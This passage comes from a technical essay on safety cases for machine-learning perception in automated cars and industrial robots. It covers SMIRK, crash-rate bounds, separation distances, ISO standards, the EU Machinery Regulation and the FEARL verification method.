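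Their upper bound of 2.2 crashes in 10 million frames allows a crash every 125 hours at 40 km/h. They assume that the car approaches a stopped car every 500 m, which at that speed is 80 approaches an hour. The true crash rate may be far lower, but no regulator should accept this bound as it stands.

The calculation also shows that the next step is to collect more data from crowded scenes. They account for almost 90% of the bound, even though the detector did slightly better in them, and an overall accuracy score would not have revealed this. Their upper bound is high because there were only 67 frames. If more data brought it down to 6.7%, the overall bound would fall by a factor of more than eight, with no change to the detector.

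The assumption of independent misses is much harder to defend. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that it fails for unusual cars, which a detector may miss in every frame. Suppose, for illustration, that one stopped car in 1,000 has a shape that the detector never recognises. Then at least one approach in 1,000 produces the dangerous sequence, ten times the calculated bound. Salay and colleagues propose a separate calculation for unusual cars, but the developer would first have to find out which cars those are.

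A complete case would need a pattern for every hazard, plus an allowance for hazards that nobody listed. Salay and colleagues suggest making that allowance with a catalogue of situations that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. They note that this assumes an automated car crashes in the same situations as human drivers, which seems doubtful for a car that may fail to recognise an unusual trailer in broad daylight.

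### Good process and low risk

The main objection to a safety case like SMIRK's is that it gives stronger evidence of careful work than of low risk. The team inspected documents, separated the data, kept logs and had different engineers run the tests, but a team could do all of this well and still produce a dangerous detector.

The test results are supposed to rule that out, but *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, by Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, explains why a good score may not be enough. The test images must be able to reveal the relevant faults and must represent the conditions of use. The score must be related to safety and must also hold for causes of failure that nobody has identified. Each of these claims needs its own argument and evidence.

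Burton and colleagues illustrate the first condition with a network trained to detect pedestrians in street photographs. They identified features in the network that respond mainly to the lower half of the body. Ten of these were active for 80% to 85% of pedestrians, but for only 5% to 25% when they covered the lower half. The network could get a good average score on a test set that includes some partly hidden pedestrians without the score revealing this dependence. The experiment doesn't measure how many detections the network loses, though, and in the published example the network still detects a woman whose legs are covered.

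Paterson and colleagues reply that AMLAS is meant to connect the hazards of the whole system to the requirements for the network, and that developers should combine it with guidance on the rest of the system. They regard SMIRK as encouraging independent evidence for the method. But they also list open questions that the objection depends on, including how to define precise safety metrics for a network and how to justify the criteria for data.

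A better reply is that good process makes faults easier to find. AMLAS requires independent verification, and Borg and colleagues chose to report the results separately for men, women and children. Without those counts, readers of the paper could not have noticed the construction worker. But the objection is right about what the case establishes, because the case contains no estimate of how often a car with SMIRK would hit someone, and none can be derived from its numerical limits. A developer who wants to claim low risk also needs something like ISCaP, with evidence for its assumptions.

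### A learned driver without a separate detector

SMIRK's requirements and ISCaP's calculation both depend on comparing a detector's output with labelled images. For a vision-language-action model, the evidence has to come from whole drives instead. Test drives, like SMIRK's 25 scenarios, directly measure the outcome that ultimately matters, which is whether the car hits people.

Yu and colleagues derived SimLingo's two goals, rejecting dangerous instructions and accepting safe ones, by extending standard hazard analysis. They considered what could go wrong in each driving situation if the car obeyed a dangerous instruction, then added "safe events", which describe what should happen when it obeys a safe one. Each goal has an argument template that other developers can reuse. Both goals are necessary because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first.

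Yu and colleagues emphasise that whether an instruction is safe depends on the situation. An instruction to reverse is dangerous if someone is standing behind the car, and the car can reject it for that reason only if it has perceived the person. The goal about instructions therefore still includes an unstated claim about perception. Yu and colleagues give the structure of the argument but no measured failure rates, so it remains a plan for a safety case.

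To complete the safety case, a developer would have to replace the miss rates per image with rates of dangerous behaviour over whole drives, measured separately for children, construction workers and other groups. ISCaP derived its bound of one crash in 10,000 approaches from 1,546 labelled frames. To support the same claim by driving, at 95% confidence, testers would need about 30,000 approaches without a crash. They would not have to assume that misses are independent, because a car that the network never recognises would cause a crash in the test, but the test drives would have to include such cars in realistic numbers.

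A single network also needs more testing after retraining. In ISCaP, a new detector changes only the error rates per frame, and the analysis of braking and exposure still applies. Retraining a single network may change how the car brakes as well as what it detects, so the developer has to repeat the drives. When a drive fails, the developer can't check whether perception caused the failure by giving the policy the true positions of the objects, the way COAP's developers did.

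The check for unfamiliar inputs needs a replacement too. Borg and colleagues first gave their autoencoder the whole camera image. It detected major changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but an unfamiliar object had too little effect on the total error. The check worked only when they gave the autoencoder just the part of the image inside the detector's box. The developer of a vision-language-action model could add a separate detector to provide such a box, but that detector would need a safety case like SMIRK's.

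## Industrial robots that keep learned perception out of the safety function

SMIRK brakes only if its trained detector finds the pedestrian, so its safety case has to show that the detector rarely misses one. Builders of industrial robots usually avoid this problem. They use a trained network to choose what the robot picks up, and a separate sensor and controller, which contain no trained model, to protect people.

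Suppose an arm moves parcels from a conveyor to a pallet. A neural network uses camera images to find the next parcel and choose a grasp. A safety laser scanner near the floor measures distances in a horizontal plane around the arm. If anything enters a zone that engineers marked out in advance, a safety controller stops the arm, and the network cannot cancel the stop.

The arm stops whether the scanner detects a leg, a trolley or an empty box in the zone, so the scanner doesn't have to recognise people. The safety case therefore needs no claim that the network recognises a person, estimates the distance to them or reacts in time. It still needs a claim about measured distance, like G4 for the office robot, but here the distance comes from a scanner whose errors engineers can measure.

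### Performance levels

ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions by performance level:

| Performance level | Fewer than one dangerous failure in |
|---|---|
| a | 10,000 hours |
| b | 100,000 hours |
| c | about 330,000 hours |
| d | 1 million hours |
| e | 10 million hours |

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, required by default that safety functions meet performance level d and that no single fault disable them.

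These figures cover random hardware faults, such as a relay that sticks. Engineers calculate them from the failure rates of the parts, the share of faults that self-tests detect, and an allowance for faults that disable both channels at once. The calculation excludes design errors, which the standard addresses through rules for development and testing.

A network that misses a person has a systematic fault. The electronics work correctly, and every copy of the network would miss the same person. Running the network on a computer rated at performance level d therefore doesn't mean its detections meet that level.

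Design faults are easier to rule out for a scanner than for a network, because a scanner's detection depends mainly on an object's distance, size and reflectivity. Testers can place a black cylinder that reflects about 2% of the light at the edge of the zone. If the scanner detects it, lighter objects of the same size should be easier to detect. Nobody can order a network's inputs from hard to easy this way. SMIRK, for example, handled people in office clothes well but often rejected the construction worker.

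Suppose a regulator nevertheless applied the level d figure to missed people, and people approached the arm ten times an hour. The detector could then miss at most one approach in 10 million. By the 3/n rule, testers would need about 30 million approaches without a miss to show that it met this limit.

### The protective separation distance

The zone has to be large enough for the arm to stop before a person can reach it. ISO/TS 15066, a specification from 2016, gives the required distance as a sum. In slightly simplified form:

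S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z

- v_h: the person's speed, taken as 1.6 m/s if the system doesn't measure it
- T_r: the reaction time of the sensor and controller
- T_s: the time the robot takes to stop
- v_r: the robot's speed towards the person
- B: the robot's stopping distance
- C: an allowance for how far a person can reach before the sensor detects them
- Z: the uncertainty in the measured positions

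Let the arm move at 1 m/s, react in 0.1 seconds and brake evenly for 0.4 seconds. The person walks 0.80 m in that half second. The arm travels 0.10 m before it starts to brake and 0.20 m while braking. With 1.2 m for C and 0.1 m for Z, the distance is 2.40 m. These values are illustrative, as are those for the other speeds, which assume the same deceleration:

| Arm speed | Stopping time | Person walks | Arm travels | Distance with 1.3 m of allowances |
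|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.32 m | 0.04 m | 1.66 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.4 s | 0.80 m | 0.30 m | 2.40 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.8 s | 1.44 m | 1.00 m | 3.74 m |

The first term corrects the worst mistake in the office robot's safety case, the assumption that nobody walks towards the robot while it brakes. But the formula still uses walking speed, and someone running at 3 m/s would cover 1.5 m in the half second instead of 0.8 m.

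A slower sensor also increases the distance given by the formula. At 1 m/s, each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 cm. A learned detector that needs several images to confirm a person would therefore need a larger zone, even if it never missed anyone.

### Hazards that remain

The arm can drop a parcel when nobody has entered the zone, and a protective stop may make this more likely by jerking the load. Someone who then walks up to the stationary arm may be standing beneath a parcel held up only by suction. Even if the scanner stops the arm correctly, the safety case still needs evidence that the grip holds, including when the power fails. If a learned network chooses the grasp, that evidence has to account for the network's choices.

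A parcel's contents can also be dangerous. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* describes a 2018 accident at a New Jersey fulfilment centre, where a robot punctured an aerosol can of bear repellent. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site, and 24 went to hospital. A scanner that stopped the robot whenever a worker approached would not have prevented this. If a network chooses objects and some of them are hazardous, a wrong label can affect safety even though the network is not used to detect people.

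The scanner detects only what crosses its scanning plane. A plane 20 cm above the floor detects the legs of someone walking in from the aisle, but it may miss a worker who climbs over the conveyor or leans across a table from outside the zone. Engineers have to anticipate such cases and address them with fences, extra sensors and a restart button outside the cell.

### ISO 10218 and the guidance on AI

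ISO revised both parts of ISO 10218 in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the gripper, the conveyor and the fences. The new edition incorporates the ISO/TS 15066 material on robots working near people and is more explicit about the performance that individual safety functions need. It gives no method for showing that a trained network reaches that performance.

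The technical guidance on this, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), sorts uses of AI by how closely they are connected to the safety function. The parcel robot's network belongs at the most distant level, where the AI is outside the function and sufficient separation keeps it from interfering. A network that itself triggers the protective stop belongs at the closest level.

The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. They are not sufficient for Class II, but developers can identify the required properties and other methods for achieving them. No known set of methods is sufficient for Class III. A simple learned threshold might be in Class I, but a large image network is at best in Class II. The report contains guidance rather than requirements, so it doesn't give assessors criteria for passing a system. ISO and IEC planned to supply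 requirements in a further specification, TS 22440.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, machines new to the EU market must comply with the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which replaces a directive from 2006. The regulation covers several of the hazards above. For example, control systems must prevent any piece the machine holds from falling, even when the power or the network connection fails.

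Annex I of the regulation lists products that need a stricter assessment. Part A includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" if they ensure safety functions. It also includes machinery with built-in systems of this kind, but only those systems need the stricter assessment. The parcel robot's grasping network is outside this category as long as it performs no safety function.

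Manufacturers check most machines for compliance themselves, but a third party must assess the products in Part A, as the European Parliament explains in its summary of the law. This third party is a notified body, which a member state has authorised to assess products. It may examine the design and leave the manufacturer to ensure that production matches it, approve and monitor the manufacturer's whole quality system, or check each unit.

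The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", and it is unclear whether the term covers a network that stops learning before sale. Cristal Standards (2025) argues that it does, because the network's behaviour evolved during training and may still be unpredictable. The article appears alongside advertisements for compliance and AI assurance services, so its publisher would benefit from a broad reading.

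A better argument for the broad reading comes from the recitals, where the European Union gives the reasons for its rules. They justify third-party assessment by citing "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity". A frozen network depends on its training data and is opaque, just like one that keeps learning.

The next recital seems to favour the narrow reading. It exempts "software incapable of learning or evolving" that is programmed only to execute certain automated functions. A frozen network can't learn, though it is questionable whether anyone "programmed" it in the usual sense. Other provisions also seem to address learning after sale, such as the requirement to prevent dangerous changes to a machine's settings during its learning phase. The narrow reading fits the wording better than the broad one does, but is a worse fit for the stated reasons.

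The official guide has not settled this. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, updated in November 2026, reports that the official guide's editors had not yet fully approved the draft on AI safety functions. The official guide won't be binding in any case, because only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

For a detector sold as a separate product, the dispute may matter less than it seems. Part B of the same annex lists protective devices that detect people. The minutes of the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025) confirm that makers of these devices can avoid third-party assessment only if harmonised standards, which the EU officially recognises, cover the device.

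*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, reports that no harmonised standards on AI are available yet under the regulation. The maker of a learned detector sold separately would therefore probably need a notified body under either reading. The dispute matters more for a robot maker that builds a frozen detector into its own machine, because the Part B entry seems to cover only devices sold separately.

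### How the Digital Omnibus changed the link to the AI Act

Until July 2026, a learned safety component in a machine was subject to both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, removed most of this overlap. It moved machinery to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so the Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI no longer apply directly to machinery.

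The European Commission must reintroduce corresponding requirements through the Machinery Regulation, on matters such as training data, accuracy, human oversight and incident reporting. These must apply by 2 August 2028. Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may use recognised standards under the AI Act to show compliance.

From January 2027 until the new requirements apply, a learned safety component must meet only the regulation's existing rules. For self-evolving systems, these include keeping the machine within its defined task and movement space and storing data on safety-related decisions for a year. Those records, like the Tempe logs, could help investigators explain an accident, but they could not be used to show that another is unlikely.

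The dispute about frozen networks also affects the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, due in 2028. Under the Act, a safety component in a product counts as high-risk only if the product requires third-party assessment. If a frozen detector built into a robot doesn't count as self-evolving, the robot may not require that assessment, and the requirements might then not apply to the detector.

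### Whether a learned detector should stop the robot

There is little public evidence of learned detectors in certified safety functions. At the European Commission's meeting in April 2025, a representative of the European standards bodies said that few machines seemed to use AI-based safety systems and that he knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI. EUROGIP mentions vision systems that detect humans as an example of AI that affects safety, but names no certified product, performance level or test result.

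A buyer who is offered a certified "AI safety camera" should check what the certificate covers. It may cover only the distance measurement and the stop circuit, and not the network that recognises people. If the certificate covers the network, the buyer should ask for the miss rate, the test conditions and the number of independent encounters.

In EHS Today, Michael Bearman, the safety officer at Vecna Robotics, argues that AI should never perform the safety function. He says that nobody fully understands how an AI safety system will behave in every situation, and that it has no true fail-safe. He compares a detection error to a chatbot's invented answer, except that the error involves a 3,000-pound vehicle near workers.

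The comparison with chatbots is weak, because a person detector doesn't generate text and developers can measure how often it misses people. But Bearman is right that a level d scanner has supporting evidence that a network lacks. He also recommends that the safety layer follow defined, verifiable logic, which a reviewer can check in advance.

Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *The Rise of Human-Robot Interaction*, written by a supplier of robot safety products, takes the opposite view, presenting human-detection models as the main trend in warehouse safety and arguing that safety must not reduce performance. There is also a safety argument for these models, because a scanner that stops the robot for every trolley gives workers a reason to bypass it, and a camera can detect someone leaning over the scanner's plane.

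Some systems require people to carry something a sensor can detect, so that the system doesn't have to recognise them. At the Commission's meeting, a trade union research institute pointed out that some workers have to wear special "detectable" clothing or connectors. The safety argument then depends on everyone near the machine wearing the equipment, including a visitor or a driver who has just arrived, instead of on a claim about a network.

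Developers can get part of the benefit of learned detection by letting the network add stops but never cancel one from the scanner. If the scanner alone is good enough, a miss by the network leaves the robot as safe as it would be without the network, and a false alarm only wastes time, assuming an extra stop is harmless. But if the developer later relies on the camera to shrink the scanner's zone or let the arm move faster, the network becomes part of the safety function and needs the evidence that the separate scanner was supposed to make unnecessary.

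### Adelard's argument for a safety monitor

Even with separate channels, someone has to argue that the protective one is sufficient. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the London consultancy Adelard, wrote a set of argument templates for the British defence research laboratory Dstl. One template structures the argument about a monitor around a learned component, whereas AMLAS covers the component itself. The monitor checks the whole system, unlike the one that reads TaxiNet's neurons.

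The template divides the monitor into three guards and adds recovery actions. For the parcel robot, they could work like this:

| Part | What it could check or do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental guard | Detect dust or sunlight that the scanner can't cope with | Tests at the limits of the operating domain |
| Health guard | Detect a dirty scanner window or a broken cable | Deliberately introduced faults |
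| Behaviour guard | Detect that the arm is too fast or too close to an object | Measurements of speed and distance |
| Recovery action | Stop the arm and hold the load | Brake tests with the heaviest parcel |

The templates use a notation called Claims, Argument, Evidence. The developer has to justify the claims about each guard and also a "side claim" that the guards are sufficient in combination. The side claim is the hardest part of the argument, because each guard may work perfectly while a worker climbs over the conveyor, which none of them covers.

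Bloomfield and colleagues use "defeaters" to look for such gaps. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false. The case of the worker on the conveyor would rebut the claim that the monitor detects everyone who approaches. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim. If all the brake tests used an empty gripper, they are weak evidence that the brakes can stop an arm carrying 20 kg. The developer has to answer each defeater with new evidence, a changed design or a narrower claim, so the argument grows.

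The recovery action can fail too. Stopping is a good default for an arm or a wheeled robot, but Bearman points out that a two-legged robot, which can weigh up to 150 pounds, falls over when it loses power. Cutting the power when a person comes near could therefore injure them.

### FEARL: verifying a small network that receives lidar distances

After a protective stop, the robot can only wait. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) try to build obstacle avoidance into a robot's learned control. Their system, FEARL, has two networks. A large one, the controller, condenses the camera image and the instruction into a short list of numbers. A small one uses these numbers and readings from a safety sensor to choose the action.

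The small network has two layers of 32 units, so existing verification tools can analyse it. In the indoor test, its safety sensor is a lidar with 11 rays spread over the half-circle in front of the robot. The network chooses between turning left, turning right and driving forward. One of the five safety rules is that it must not choose "forward" when the three middle rays measure at most 0.2 m.

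The condensed numbers from the controller always lie between −1 and 1, and the verifier checks every possible combination of them. Wherever a rule is certified, it therefore holds even if the large model misreads the image completely. This is a stronger separation than relying on tests of the large model.

The verifier divides the possible inputs into a certified region and a remainder. In the certified region, the robot carries out the small network's choice directly. Elsewhere, a shield checks the choice against the rules and replaces it if necessary. The results in simulation were:

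| Test | Share of inputs certified | Success without and with shield | Rule violations or collisions without and with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 100% and 100% | 0% and 0% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 73.1% and 71.3% | 1.3% and 0% |
| Indoor, vision-language-action model | 91.2% | 80.1% and 68.2% | 2.7% and 0% |
| Outdoor, four-legged robot | 82.7% | 89.6% and 87.2% | 1.6% and 0% |

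Corsi and colleagues describe the performance losses as small, which is fair for three of the tests. But the vision-language-action model lost about 12 percentage points, even though the shield changed only 1.13% of its actions.

An indoor version also ran on a real wheeled robot, in an area of about 2.5 by 1.8 m. In 18 runs with the shield, the robot reached its goal 61.1% of the time and never collided. Without the shield, it reached its goal just as often but collided in 27.8% of runs. The shield seems to help, though with so few runs, the true collision rate with it could still be as high as about 15%, at 95% confidence.

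The certificate is statistical because the verifier relies on sampled points. In simulation, the target was at most 0.5% unsafe inputs within the certified region, with 99.99% confidence. The 0.5% is a share of the volume of possible inputs, which a robot doesn't visit evenly. If some inputs came up 100 times as often as under even coverage, the paper's formula would allow violations in up to 39% of steps in the indoor test.

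With five simple rules and three actions, the shield could check every action with almost no computation, and the 0.5% would no longer matter. The certified region would still show how rarely the shield needs to intervene. Skipping the check makes more sense for robots with continuous movements, because finding a safe replacement action can be slow.

The rules also need review. The rays are 18° apart, so a shin 11 cm wide, standing 20 cm straight ahead, would interrupt only one or two of them. In that case, none of the five rules, read literally, forbids driving forward. If obstacles are close on both sides, the rules together forbid all three of the robot's actions, and it has no "stop" action.

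A reviewer would also question how the real robot prepares its lidar data. If a ray has no valid reading, the software sets it to the maximum range of 3 m, so a failed measurement looks like open space. The software also averages each ray over the last three to five scans, and the lidar makes about ten scans a second. If a person appears 20 cm away where the lidar had measured 3 m, a five-scan average needs another 0.4 seconds to fall to 20 cm. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 64 cm in that time.

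FEARL is therefore no substitute for the industrial scanner. In simulation, the indoor robot drives at up to 0.25 m/s. At that speed, the separation formula gave 1.66 m, or 0.36 m even without the allowances for reach and measurement error. FEARL's 0.2 m threshold is for avoiding obstacles and includes no allowance for a person walking towards the robot.

The small network still depends on the large model for everything about the task. In one indoor version, it receives numbers that encode the chosen target, the positions of all three targets, and the robot's own position and heading. If these are wrong, the robot may avoid every wall but drive to the wrong place. During one real run, the tracking system reported a false position, and the robot lost its way but kept avoiding obstacles.

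The outdoor version has less protection against such an error because its safety sensor reports the robot's position and heading instead of distances to obstacles. If the reported position is wrong, the robot can cross the boundary while every rule appears to hold. Corsi and colleagues also acknowledge that FEARL can't enforce rules that depend on recognising objects, such as not putting a glass near the edge of a table.
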